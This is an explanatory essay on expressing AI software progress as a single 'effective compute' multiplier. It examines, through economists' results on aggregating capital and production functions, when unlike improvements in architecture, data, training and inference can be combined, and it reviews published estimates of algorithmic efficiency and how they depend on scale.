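# Measuring AI software progress as one number, and the economics of adding up unlike things

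## How AI software progress came to be stated as one quantity

AI systems have improved because developers have used far more computing power to build them and because researchers have found better ways to use that power. Anyone with the right records can count the computing power, but the better methods are harder to add up because they have little in common. They include new network designs, cleaner training text, better training recipes and tricks for running the finished model. Forecasters often express them all as one multiplier on computing power and call the product "effective compute". If software has improved tenfold on this measure, one operation today does the work of ten operations with the older software.

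Economists faced a similar problem long ago, first with price indexes and then when they tried to measure the capital of a whole economy. They worked out the conditions under which unlike things can be added up into one quantity, and what goes wrong when those conditions fail. Effective compute deserves the same scrutiny, because several forecasts of how fast AI could speed up its own development depend on it.

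### Training, inference and loss

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs the network on many examples and changes the parameters slightly each time to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do some work. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research group Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a running cost. A developer pays once to train the model and can then copy its parameters freely, but pays for every use.

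The unit of work in both stages is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at full speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. One H100 would take about ten years to perform that many operations.

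Loss is a model's average error in predicting text, and lower is better. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word-fragment). The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If *p* were always one in ten, the loss would be ln 10, about 2.3. Researchers often report the exponential of the loss, called the perplexity. In this case it is 10, the same as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words.

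Loss is itself a candidate for the single number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own loss record for 13 models and proposed that developers use loss to compare their models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to this record and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. These rates do not isolate software progress, because bigger training runs also lower loss. They also depend on the test text, which came from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss also covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among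 other things, to solve science problems and write code.

### Four kinds of better software

The translation systems of 2014 took in a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer, introduced three years later, is the architecture (network layout) behind today's language models, and it handles all the words of a passage at once. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated that the Transformer needed 61 times fewer training operations than the 2014 systems to reach the same score on a standard translation test.

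Better data can save as much computing as a better network. GPT-2, from 2019, was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully chosen collection of educational pages. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, attributes an eightfold reduction in nanochat's cost to better data, but presents that figure only as a guess that fits the total reduction.

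A training method determines how developers use a given amount of compute. Until 2022, developers built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on. That year a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that training a smaller model on more text gave better results for the same compute. Aschenbrenner counts this as an efficiency gain of threefold or more.

Inference methods change how people run a model without changing its parameters. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Aschenbrenner estimates that it can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems.

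### The formula

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the definition in one line:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{physical compute}$$

The software factor is the number of operations with an older, baseline method that one operation with the new method replaces. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A 2025 training run of 10^25 FLOP would then count as 10^26 effective FLOP, in units of 2020 compute.

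Researchers infer the software factor by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much compute is needed to reach it. Epoch AI describes "software efficiency" as getting the same capability from less training compute. It estimates this statistically, attributing part of the gain in frontier models to larger training runs and the rest to better software.

Because the formula is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

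$$\log_{10}(S \times C) = \log_{10} S + \log_{10} C$$

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a tenfold gain counts as 1, a hundredfold gain as 2 and a threefold gain as roughly 0.5. Counted this way, gains that multiply can be added. For example, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests breaking this fall into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering optimisations and 8 for better data. The factors multiply to 600 (6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8), and their orders of magnitude add up to 2.78 (0.78 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.90). Growth rates add in the same way, so if software and compute each gain half an order of magnitude a year, effective compute gains a full order of magnitude a year.

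The size of nanochat's software gain also depends on whether it is counted in dollars or in FLOP. Engineering optimisations mostly keep the chips busier, so they save time and money without reducing the number of operations. The gain is 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 100 if counted in dollars, but 40 if counted in FLOP, because the factor of 2.5 for engineering is left out.

Extra inference compute has to be converted into an equivalent amount of training compute before the two can be combined. *GATE* does this by multiplying training compute by ι^(1/m), where ι is the factor by which inference compute increases and m is between about 1 and 2. With m = 2, a model that took 10^30 FLOP to train and runs with a hundred times the usual inference compute counts as a model trained with 10^31 FLOP. The conversion works only over a few orders of magnitude, because beyond that, more inference compute can't make up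 for a model that is too small for the task.

### From AlexNet to counting orders of magnitude

People compared software progress with hardware progress well before the current wave of AI. In 2013 Katja Grace looked at several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and similar problems, and judged the gains from better algorithms to be roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better machines. Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, took up the comparison for neural networks. They preferred to measure progress in compute because the field reported it in accuracy, translation scores, game ratings and loss, and nobody could compare a gain in one with a gain in another. Even on a single measure, gains of the same size were not equivalent, since going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89 to 94. They argued that if performance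 is held constant, every improvement can be expressed as a reduction in the operations needed to reach it.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in the field. AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test set. They trained a series of later networks until each did as well, and calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. By 2018 the best network needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet had, and by 2019, 44 times less.

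Over the same six years to 2018, the compute in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold. Researchers had more operations and could do 25 times as much with each, so Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two gains to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They said this estimate was more speculative than the rest of the paper. They described effective compute as the compute it would take to match the models of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

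The two factors describe different systems. The factor of 300,000 comes from the largest training runs of any kind, which by 2020 included programs for Go, the video game Dota and language. The factor of 25 comes from small image classifiers reaching a standard that was already six years old. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for the large systems, since translation had gained about 60-fold in three years. The 25 was also sensitive to details. For example, AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the 44 would have been 30. Reducing the 25 in the same proportion gives about 17, which lowers the 7.5 million to about 5.1 million.

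Their warning about new capabilities has held up better than the estimate. If the old method could hardly do the task at all, scaling it up would take an astronomical amount of compute, and the ratio "might not have much meaning". For such cases they recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute, but most later users of effective compute have kept the ratio.

Aschenbrenner made it a common way of talking in 2024, under the name "counting the OOMs", for orders of magnitude. He estimated that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, physical compute had grown by 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and better algorithms had added another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He expected 3 to 6 more by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and inferred another jump in ability as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He put chain of thought, tools and other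 ways of getting more out of a finished model into a separate category, "unhobbling". He acknowledged that these gains were hard to put on the same scale as the rest, but judged them to be roughly similar in size.

### Why takeoff models want a single level

Takeoff models simulate what happens once AI systems can do some of the research that improves AI systems, including whether each advance then speeds up the next. Davidson estimated how many years would separate AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, from AI that could do all of them. He expressed the gap in effective compute, with a best guess of four orders of magnitude and a plausible range of one to eight. In his simulation, closing the gap takes about twelve years on human investment alone. It takes about five when AI automates a growing share of the work, and the median across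 many random draws of the inputs is about three.

A loop of this kind needs software to have a level. Better software gives more effective compute, which gives more capable AI, which does more research, which gives better software. To run the loop, the modeller has to say how fast software improves given how good it already is, and "how good it already is" must be a number. *GATE* uses the equation

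$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}$$

in which *S* is the software level, the left side is its growth rate, *I* is spending on software research, θ is a constant and λ is the strength of the response to spending. The exponent φ is positive when good ideas get harder to find as software improves. Now take a case simpler than *GATE*'s own, in which AI does all the research and the amount of research rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate becomes θ*S*^(λ−φ). If λ is larger than φ, every gain speeds up the next one; if it is smaller, growth slows down. So a question about the future of AI comes down to which of two exponents is bigger. With separate levels for architecture, data, training and inference, the modeller would need an equation for each, with terms for how each affects the others, and this simple test would be gone.

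The modellers acknowledge the limits of using one number. *GATE*'s stated limitations include reducing software progress to a single dimension and missing gains that vary with the size of the training run, and Davidson's model does not represent data separately. More recent work relies even more heavily on a single level of software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models the distance between present software and its ultimate limits, which presupposes a single scale for measuring that distance.

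### In what units?

Published rates of software progress are surprisingly close, but they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them and makes fun of their agreement, with some justification. Epoch AI found that the number of training operations needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 at a fourfold gain a year, which is a halving every six months. He explained his figure in dollars and included savings from running models more efficiently on their hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues arrived at threefold a year, or a halving every seven and a half months. Their figure is for the cost of running finished models and does not directly concern training.

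The factors in the examples of architecture, data, training method and inference method also apply to different things. The 61 is for a translation score, the 8 for a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, the 3 for training at a fixed budget, and the 10 for mathematics problems. Their product is 14,640, but it is hard to say what that number would measure.

*General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount better, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount hotter. Effective compute is counted in operations, which do have a good unit, but it includes a software factor that researchers can find only by holding some measure of capability fixed. *GATE* gives the unit of software as effective FLOP per FLOP, which leaves open what the effective FLOP are effective at. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson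 raised a similar problem about capital in 1953. She complained that her profession taught students to treat output as a function of labour and capital, then hurried them on before they could ask what units capital is measured in.

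## The conditions under which unlike improvements form one quantity

Suppose that a model's performance *P* depends on its training compute *C* and on a list of software components *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, such as the architecture, the data filter and the training recipe:

$$P = F(C, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

Some components are amounts, like the share of web pages that a filter throws out, and others are choices, like using the Transformer instead of an older network. Forecasters want to replace them all with a single number *A*, and whether they can depends on the shape of the function *F*.

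If performance is separable, a single number, the software level, can represent all the software improvements together. If software is also compute-augmenting, that level multiplies compute, and the product is effective compute. If the product rule holds as well, researchers can measure each improvement separately and multiply the results.

### Separability

Performance is separable if some functions *G* and *A* give

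$$P = G\big(C,\ A(s_1, \dots, s_n)\big)$$

*A* reduces the whole software list to one number, and performance depends only on that number and on compute. Two software packages with the same *A* must therefore perform equally well at every compute budget. If a higher *A* also always means better performance, two packages that perform equally well at even one budget must have the same *A*. A single pair that ties at one budget but not at another therefore shows that no such *A* exists.

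In an invented example, a developer can improve an old method with either cleaner data or a new architecture. Cleaner data cuts the compute needed to match the old method by a factor of 4, whatever the size of the run. The new architecture cuts it by a factor of 2 if the old run took 10^20 FLOP, 4 if it took 10^22 and 8 if it took 10^24. Either improvement alone therefore matches the old 10^22 run with 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so both must have the same *A*. With 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, cleaner data just matches the old 10^24 run, which the new architecture could match with half as much compute. The new architecture is better at this budget, so it must have a higher *A*. Giving each improvement a single fixed *A* therefore can't fit both budgets.

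Separability survives if both improvements depend on compute in the same way. Let *s*₁ count architecture improvements and *s*₂ count data improvements, and let

$$P = C^{\,0.05 + 0.01 s_1 + 0.005 s_2}$$

Two data improvements are worth one architecture improvement at every budget, so the exponent itself can serve as *A*.

The general test for smooth functions comes from Leontief (1947), in *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables*, and from a second paper of the same year, *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*. The MIT economist Franklin Fisher restates the theorem in a later paper, *Aggregate Production Functions* (1981): a group of variables forms an aggregate if and only if the marginal rates of substitution inside the group do not depend on anything outside it. A marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one thing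 that makes up for losing a little of another. For software, the condition is that

$$\frac{\partial F / \partial s_i}{\partial F / \partial s_j}$$

does not change with *C*, for any two components *i* and *j*.

If *A* exists, each component affects performance only by changing *A*. The effect of *A* on performance then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels, so the ratio does not depend on *C*. Conversely, if the ratio never depends on *C*, then packages that tie at one budget tie at every budget, and performance at any fixed budget can serve as *A*. Components that are choices have no derivatives, so the test for them is whether packages that tie at one budget also tie at every other.

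Separability only gives a ranking of software. If *A* is a valid index, so is its square or its logarithm, because *G* can be adjusted to offset the change. Suppose *A* grows tenfold a year, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Its base-10 logarithm goes from 1 to 2 to 3, so it grows by 100 per cent in the first year and 50 per cent in the second. Both series describe the software equally well. Using a takeoff model to determine whether software growth is speeding up therefore requires a stronger condition that fixes the scale.

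### Compute-augmenting software

Effective compute needs performance to take the form

$$P = G\big(A(s_1, \dots, s_n) \times C\big)$$

Better software then has the same effect as more operations. If *A* doubles, half the compute does the same work, which fixes the scale of *A* once a baseline is chosen.

To see what the condition demands, compare two methods at many budgets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define a compute-equivalent gain function *f*(*C*), such that a new method using *C*/*f*(*C*) operations matches an old method using *C*. A compute multiplier is the value of that function at one chosen budget. If software is compute-augmenting, the two methods match when

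$$A_{\text{new}} \times \frac{C}{f(C)} = A_{\text{old}} \times C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(C) = \frac{A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}}}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on *C*, so the gain function is flat. Conversely, if every package has a flat gain function relative to one baseline method, then any package at budget *C* performs like the baseline at budget *A* × *C*, where *A* is the package's multiplier.

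The cleaner data in the invented example passes this test, with a multiplier of 4 at every size. The formula with the growing exponent fails it, although it is separable. One architecture improvement raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, and solving for the matching budget gives a multiplier of *f*(*C*) = *C*^(1/6), which is 1,000 at 10^18 FLOP and 10,000 at 10^24. A software level exists in this case, but no single compute multiplier applies at every size.

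Flat gain functions also imply that all methods have the same performance ceiling, since any method can match another with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that when a method stops improving, the gain function may be undefined beyond that point, because no amount of compute would let that method match the other.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how a working model builds the condition in. It relates capability to the logarithm of training compute by a straight line:

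$$P = k \ln C + b$$

Its main estimate of software progress assumes that better software raises only the intercept *b*. The right-hand side equals *k* ln(*e*^(*b*/*k*) × *C*), so this is compute-augmenting software with *A* = *e*^(*b*/*k*). The paper also considers software that makes the line steeper. With the budget held fixed, the gain from such software can be much larger for big budgets than for small ones. If only the slope *k* changed, *k* could measure the level of software, but it would not be a multiplier on compute.

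The worst case is a mixture in which some improvements raise *b* and others raise *k*. One extra unit of *k* is then worth ln *C* extra units of *b*. That trade-off depends on compute, so by Leontief's theorem even a software level does not exist. When some improvements have constant multipliers and others have multipliers that change with the size of the run, developers using different amounts of compute can disagree about which of two packages of improvements is better. People usually handle scale-dependent improvements by quoting the multiplier at a stated size, but that does not settle the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues report a mixture of both kinds of improvement from their experiments.

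Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call *P* = *A* × *C* the conventional model and give an extreme alternative:

$$P = \min(A, C) \times C$$

If compute stays at 100 in arbitrary units, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* again to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows. In the conventional model, every gain in *A* raises capability immediately. An AI system that improved its own software on a fixed stock of chips would therefore keep getting more capable under the conventional model but stall under the other formula, even though both have a single software level.

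Data is a separate input, which raises a further difficulty. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, distinguish compute-augmenting advances, which get better performance from less compute, from data-augmenting ones, which get it from less data. They found that progress in image classification was mostly compute-augmenting and halved compute requirements every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others that found mostly data-augmenting progress.

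When some improvements act like extra compute and others like extra data, performance depends on *A*₁ × *C* and *A*₂ × *D*, where *D* is the amount of data. The two software numbers can be combined into one as long as data is plentiful. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* counts word-fragments of text. If a better method makes each fragment worth *g* fragments, a developer with compute *C* can match any combination of parameters and fragments that required *g* × *C* under the old method, so the improvement has the same effect as *g* times the compute. This stops being true once the developer runs short of text, because extra compute allows more parameters but doesn't supply more data. Even a well-behaved *A* can therefore depend on the supply of text, which is part of neither the software nor the compute.

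### The product rule

Forecasters rarely measure *A* for a whole package. They measure improvements separately and multiply, which requires

$$A(s_1, \dots, s_n) = a_1(s_1) \times a_2(s_2) \times \cdots \times a_n(s_n)$$

Each improvement must contribute the same factor regardless of which others are in place. If a new architecture halves the compute needed and a new filter cuts it to a third, the two together must cut it to a sixth, in either order. The breakdown of nanochat's 600-fold saving into 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 assumes this, as does counting orders of magnitude.

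The rule that separate gains multiply fails for a simple training process with two stages. If each stage uses half the compute at every size, a run of 100 units uses 50 on each. Halving the compute needed for either stage alone reduces the total to 75, a gain of 1.33. Multiplying the two gains gives 1.78, but making both improvements reduces the total to 50, a gain of 2. Software is still compute-augmenting, because the two improvements together have the same multiplier for runs of any size.

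Cunningham and colleagues use a formula of this kind, 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂, to show how AI research could speed up and then slow down. If AI improves only one stage, the other still takes 50 units, so even a millionfold gain in the first can't raise the overall gain above 2. A forecaster who measured the rapid progress in that one stage and multiplied it into *A* would miss this limit.

Combining gains that were measured separately can also overstate the total. Two data filters that each halve the compute needed when used alone may remove mostly the same bad pages, so using both saves little more than using either one. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined several improvements to the model and its training recipe.

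### From one process to many producers

In logarithms, the product rule becomes a sum of the components' contributions. The French economist André Nataf derived a similar additive form in 1948 when he asked under what conditions an economy's total output depends only on one number for capital and one for labour, however firms divide the two among themselves.

Leontief's theorem gives a quick route to Nataf's answer when total output is the plain sum of the firms' outputs. If all labour is to form one number, the trade-off between a worker at one firm and a worker at another must not depend on how much capital either firm has. Normally it does, because a new machine makes the workers beside it more productive. The trade-off is free of capital only if each firm's output has the form

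$$y = \varphi(k) + \psi(l)$$

with one term for its capital *k* and another for its labour *l*. This is additive separability. Taken literally, a machine adds as much output with nobody to run it as it does with a full crew.

Fisher worked with a less demanding set-up. Nataf allowed any division of workers among firms, including wasteful ones, whereas Fisher assumed that workers go where they add most to total output. Each firm keeps its own capital, which embodies its technology. Under constant returns, where doubling all inputs doubles output, and with one type of capital in each firm, a single measure of capital exists if and only if the firms differ at most by capital-augmenting technical changes. All firms must share one production function *F*, and firm *v* may differ from the rest only by a number *b*ᵥ that multiplies its capital:

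$$y_v = F(b_v k_v,\ l_v)$$

Efficient allocation then gives every firm the same ratio of adjusted capital to labour, so total output is *F*(*J*, *L*), where *J* is the sum of all the *b*ᵥ*k*ᵥ and *L* is total labour. The requirement for effective compute is very similar, with *A* multiplying compute as *b*ᵥ multiplies capital.

A small change in the number of drivers a lorry needs can make it impossible to add up the capital of two haulage firms into one useful number. One firm owns 10 vans, each of which needs one driver and moves one load a day. The other owns 10 lorries. If each lorry needed two drivers and moved two loads a day, it would count as two vans, and the firms' combined capital would be 30 vans. But if each lorry moves two loads with one driver, its value in vans depends on how many drivers there are. With 25 drivers available, another lorry adds two loads a day and another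 van adds one. With only 15, ten drive the lorries and five drive vans, so another van adds nothing, while another lorry takes a driver from a van and adds one load. No single number for capital will therefore predict how much the two firms can move.

Fisher (1969), in *The Existence of Aggregate Production Functions*, found that capital tied to particular firms makes it hard to add up labour and output as well as capital. For several products to form one measure of output, all firms must in effect make the same basket of goods and differ only in scale.

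In 1981 Fisher assumed that all capital could move freely between firms, to test whether immobility was what made it hard to aggregate. A single type of capital could then always be added across firms, because its owners would move it to wherever it was most useful. Different types could be added together only if an aggregate existed within each firm and either that aggregate was the same for all firms or the firms' production functions differed only by a factor multiplying it. Fisher concluded that mobility adds no new cases to those already known, but makes either of two old ones sufficient.

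Economists have found these conditions very restrictive. Fisher called his own conditions "very strong and unlikely to be fulfilled in practice". In *Aggregation in Production Functions*, Felipe and Fisher (2003) surveyed the literature to warn their colleagues of "insurmountable aggregation problems". The economist Murray Brown concluded that "one must at the least suspend judgment on studies using such aggregates". In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, Baqaee and Farhi (2018) are more hopeful about aggregate functions in general, but they still call the conditions for adding up factors of production "hopelessly restrictive".

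These conditions are severe because of their mathematical form. Leontief's condition is an equality that must hold at every combination of inputs, so a slight change in how one machine works with labour can break it. Fisher also required an aggregate to exist for every subset of firms, arguing that otherwise one bankruptcy could destroy it. Ordinary competition does not push firms towards technologies that satisfy such equalities, and an AI developer has no reason to consider them when choosing an architecture.

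The result must also be a single quantity. Baqaee and Farhi note that an aggregate production function may not exist when final output has no single quantity index, which can happen when people buy a different mix of goods as they get richer (non-homothetic preferences). If a new training method cuts the compute needed threefold on coding tests and tenfold on mathematics tests, software can be compute-augmenting on both but have a different value of *A* for each.

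### Exact, approximate and descriptive aggregates

An exact aggregate satisfies its condition everywhere. If *A* is exact, a forecaster can change the compute, swap one component for another, and use *G* to calculate the new performance. Hardly anyone claims that AI software has an exact aggregate, and people who use a single number in practice usually defend it as close enough.

That defence is sound for small changes. Near any given training run, the effects of small percentage changes in a smooth function's inputs approximately add up. If 1 per cent more filtering improves performance by 0.02 per cent and 1 per cent more compute improves it by 0.05 per cent, then 1 per cent more filtering improves performance as much as 0.4 per cent more compute. Every component that comes in amounts can have such an exchange rate, and these rates convert small changes in software into one change in *A*.

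The exchange rates drift as compute and software change. In the growing-exponent example, where the multiplier was *C*^(1/6), a tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by about 47 per cent, which a forecaster with rough data might not notice. Over six orders of magnitude, the multiplier grows by a factor of 10. Davidson's best guess for the takeoff gap is four orders of magnitude, which is a long way to extrapolate a local exchange rate.

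*Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions* (Fisher, 1969) found that an aggregate can approximate well only if Leontief's conditions hold approximately, unless the functions become more and more irregular as the approximation improves. This left little room for economists' hope that approximate aggregates might need much weaker conditions than exact ones. For software, a multiplier that works well across a wide range of budgets is therefore evidence that trade-offs among components barely change over that range, not that large changes in them are harmless.

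A descriptive aggregate needs no condition, because it is only a calculation on what happened. The two haulage firms own 20 vehicles between them, and that count is accurate whether or not it predicts how many loads they can move. Many estimates of software progress also begin as descriptive calculations, subtracting the contribution of extra compute from the growth in performance. Cunningham and colleagues compare the remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that is not explained by more capital or labour and that economists attribute to productivity.

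*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does the calculation for time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Writing *Y* for the horizon and *g* for a growth rate, its equation is

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where ε is the percentage gain in horizon from 1 per cent more compute. Compute and software enter on equal terms, as compute-augmenting software requires. Solving for *g*_A gives software growth of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval that runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The subtraction would have produced a figure even if software and compute had combined in some quite different way, such as the formula with the minimum.

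The 3.5 can describe past models without any theory of how software works, but using it to forecast a slowdown in compute growth requires assuming that ε and software growth stay the same. Under that assumption, each percentage point off compute growth lowers the growth of the horizon by ε points. If part of the measured software gain came from methods that help only in larger runs, slower compute growth would also shrink the measured *g*_A, and the horizon would grow more slowly than forecast.

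## Whether a compute multiplier is the same at every scale

Most statistical estimates of software progress assume that an improvement's compute multiplier is the same at every scale. Experiments comparing old and new methods at several sizes suggest that this is nearly true of many small improvements, but that the most important improvements of the past decade save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs.

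### Deriving the gain from two loss curves

To find the gain function *f*(*C*), researchers train models of many sizes with the old method and the new one, and record the lowest loss at each budget. The results usually lie close to a curve of the form

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*E* is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because the text is partly unpredictable. *A* sets the size of the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as compute grows. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 21 per cent.

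Let the old method have the constants *A*₀ and α₀ and the new one *A*₁ and α₁. *E* is the same for both, since it belongs to the text. If the old method uses *C* operations and the new one *C*′, they reach the same loss when

$$A_0\,C^{-\alpha_0} = A_1\,(C')^{-\alpha_1}$$

Solving for *C*′ and dividing *C* by it gives

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{A_0}{A_1}\right)^{1/\alpha_1} C^{\,1-\alpha_0/\alpha_1}$$

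The gain is constant only if the two exponents are equal, because otherwise it depends on *C*. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with *C*, so a compute multiplier means little unless the compute budget is stated too.

The multiplier can also depend on which method's compute budget is the starting point. *f*(*C*) starts from the old method's compute, but a forecaster may prefer to start from a new model and ask how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. The two answers agree when the exponents are equal but can differ greatly otherwise.

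### The eight-month halving time

The standard estimate of 2024 took equal exponents for granted. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 more or less well-known ones themselves. They had enough information to use 231, published between 2012 and 2023. Each model had a loss on at least one of three standard collections of text, two of them drawn from Wikipedia. To these losses they fitted an equation with one term for the number of parameters *N* and one for the amount of training text *D*:

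$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b t}$$

Here *t* is the time in years, and *a* and *b* measure how fast each part of the loss falls when *N* and *D* stay the same. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by *e*^(*a*/α) and the text by *e*^(*b*/β). The fitted values were 0.004 for *a*, 0.068 for α, 0.036 for *b* and 0.040 for β. Each year, parameters became about 6 per cent more effective and text became about 2.5 times as effective. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two gains multiply to a factor of about 2.6 a year, which halves the compute needed in a little under nine months.

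Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The total is better established than its parts, since neither *a* nor *b* differs significantly from zero on its own. They extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold, although no comparison in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues quote the 22,000 figure for 2012 to 2023.

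The equation applies the same yearly gain to the smallest and the largest models. Ho and colleagues also tried three versions in which the exponents could change over time. These predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred version, explaining 88 to 91 per cent of the variation against about 91. The data are therefore compatible with constant multipliers but can't rule out ones that grow with scale. They also warned that some innovations might become obsolete in larger runs and that others might bring no benefit in small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later couldn't settle the question either, because too few of its starting models differed enough in training compute to test for scale dependence.

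Simpler comparisons also suggest that the rate of progress depends on the level of performance being matched. When Ho and colleagues skipped the regression and tracked the compute needed to match three models, the halving time was 14.9 months for one, 5.9 for another and 6.9 for the third. Erdil and Besiroglu had noticed that the pace Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition could vary about tenfold between an easy and a difficult threshold.

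A regression on calendar time can also count gains from growth in compute as gains from new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and then change only the size of their runs until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the older architecture is ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, the method would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though no algorithm had changed since the switch.

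Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a separate objection. Developers decide how much text and compute to use after small tests have shown them how good their methods are, but the regression includes only the year and not the quality of each developer's methods. If developers with better methods use less text, models trained on little text will look surprisingly good, so the regression will underestimate the value of text and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The bias reverses if the companies with the most text also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 93 per cent when quality and quantity had a correlation of −0.5, and as 16.5 per cent when the correlation was +0.5.

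Whitfill argues from the exponent β that the real bias is upward. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed, but 0.04 in the regression. Because the rate of progress is *b*/β, a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the sizes of the models in their data. Dividing the growth rate by nine would also reduce the total from 22,000 to about 3, which is less than later experiments found even in tiny models. The correction is probably too large, but it shows how much the estimate depends on β, which is hard to estimate precisely from published models.

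### Training the old architecture again

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the selection problem by training the competing methods themselves. Their older method was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading language architecture before the Transformer. It reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on C4, a public collection of web text. For each architecture, they tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and worked out how it should change with model size. They took the lowest loss at each compute budget, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the results from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

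For the modern Transformer, *A* was 86.2 and the exponent 0.093. For the LSTM they were 39.7 and 0.067. Putting these into the formula gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.093} C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx 0.00024 \times C^{0.28}$$

An LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP therefore needs about 7 times as much compute as a Transformer that matches it. For an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the factor is about 365. Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies this factor by 1.9. The formula implies that the LSTM would be more efficient below about 10^13 FLOP, although that is far below the compute levels used in the fit.

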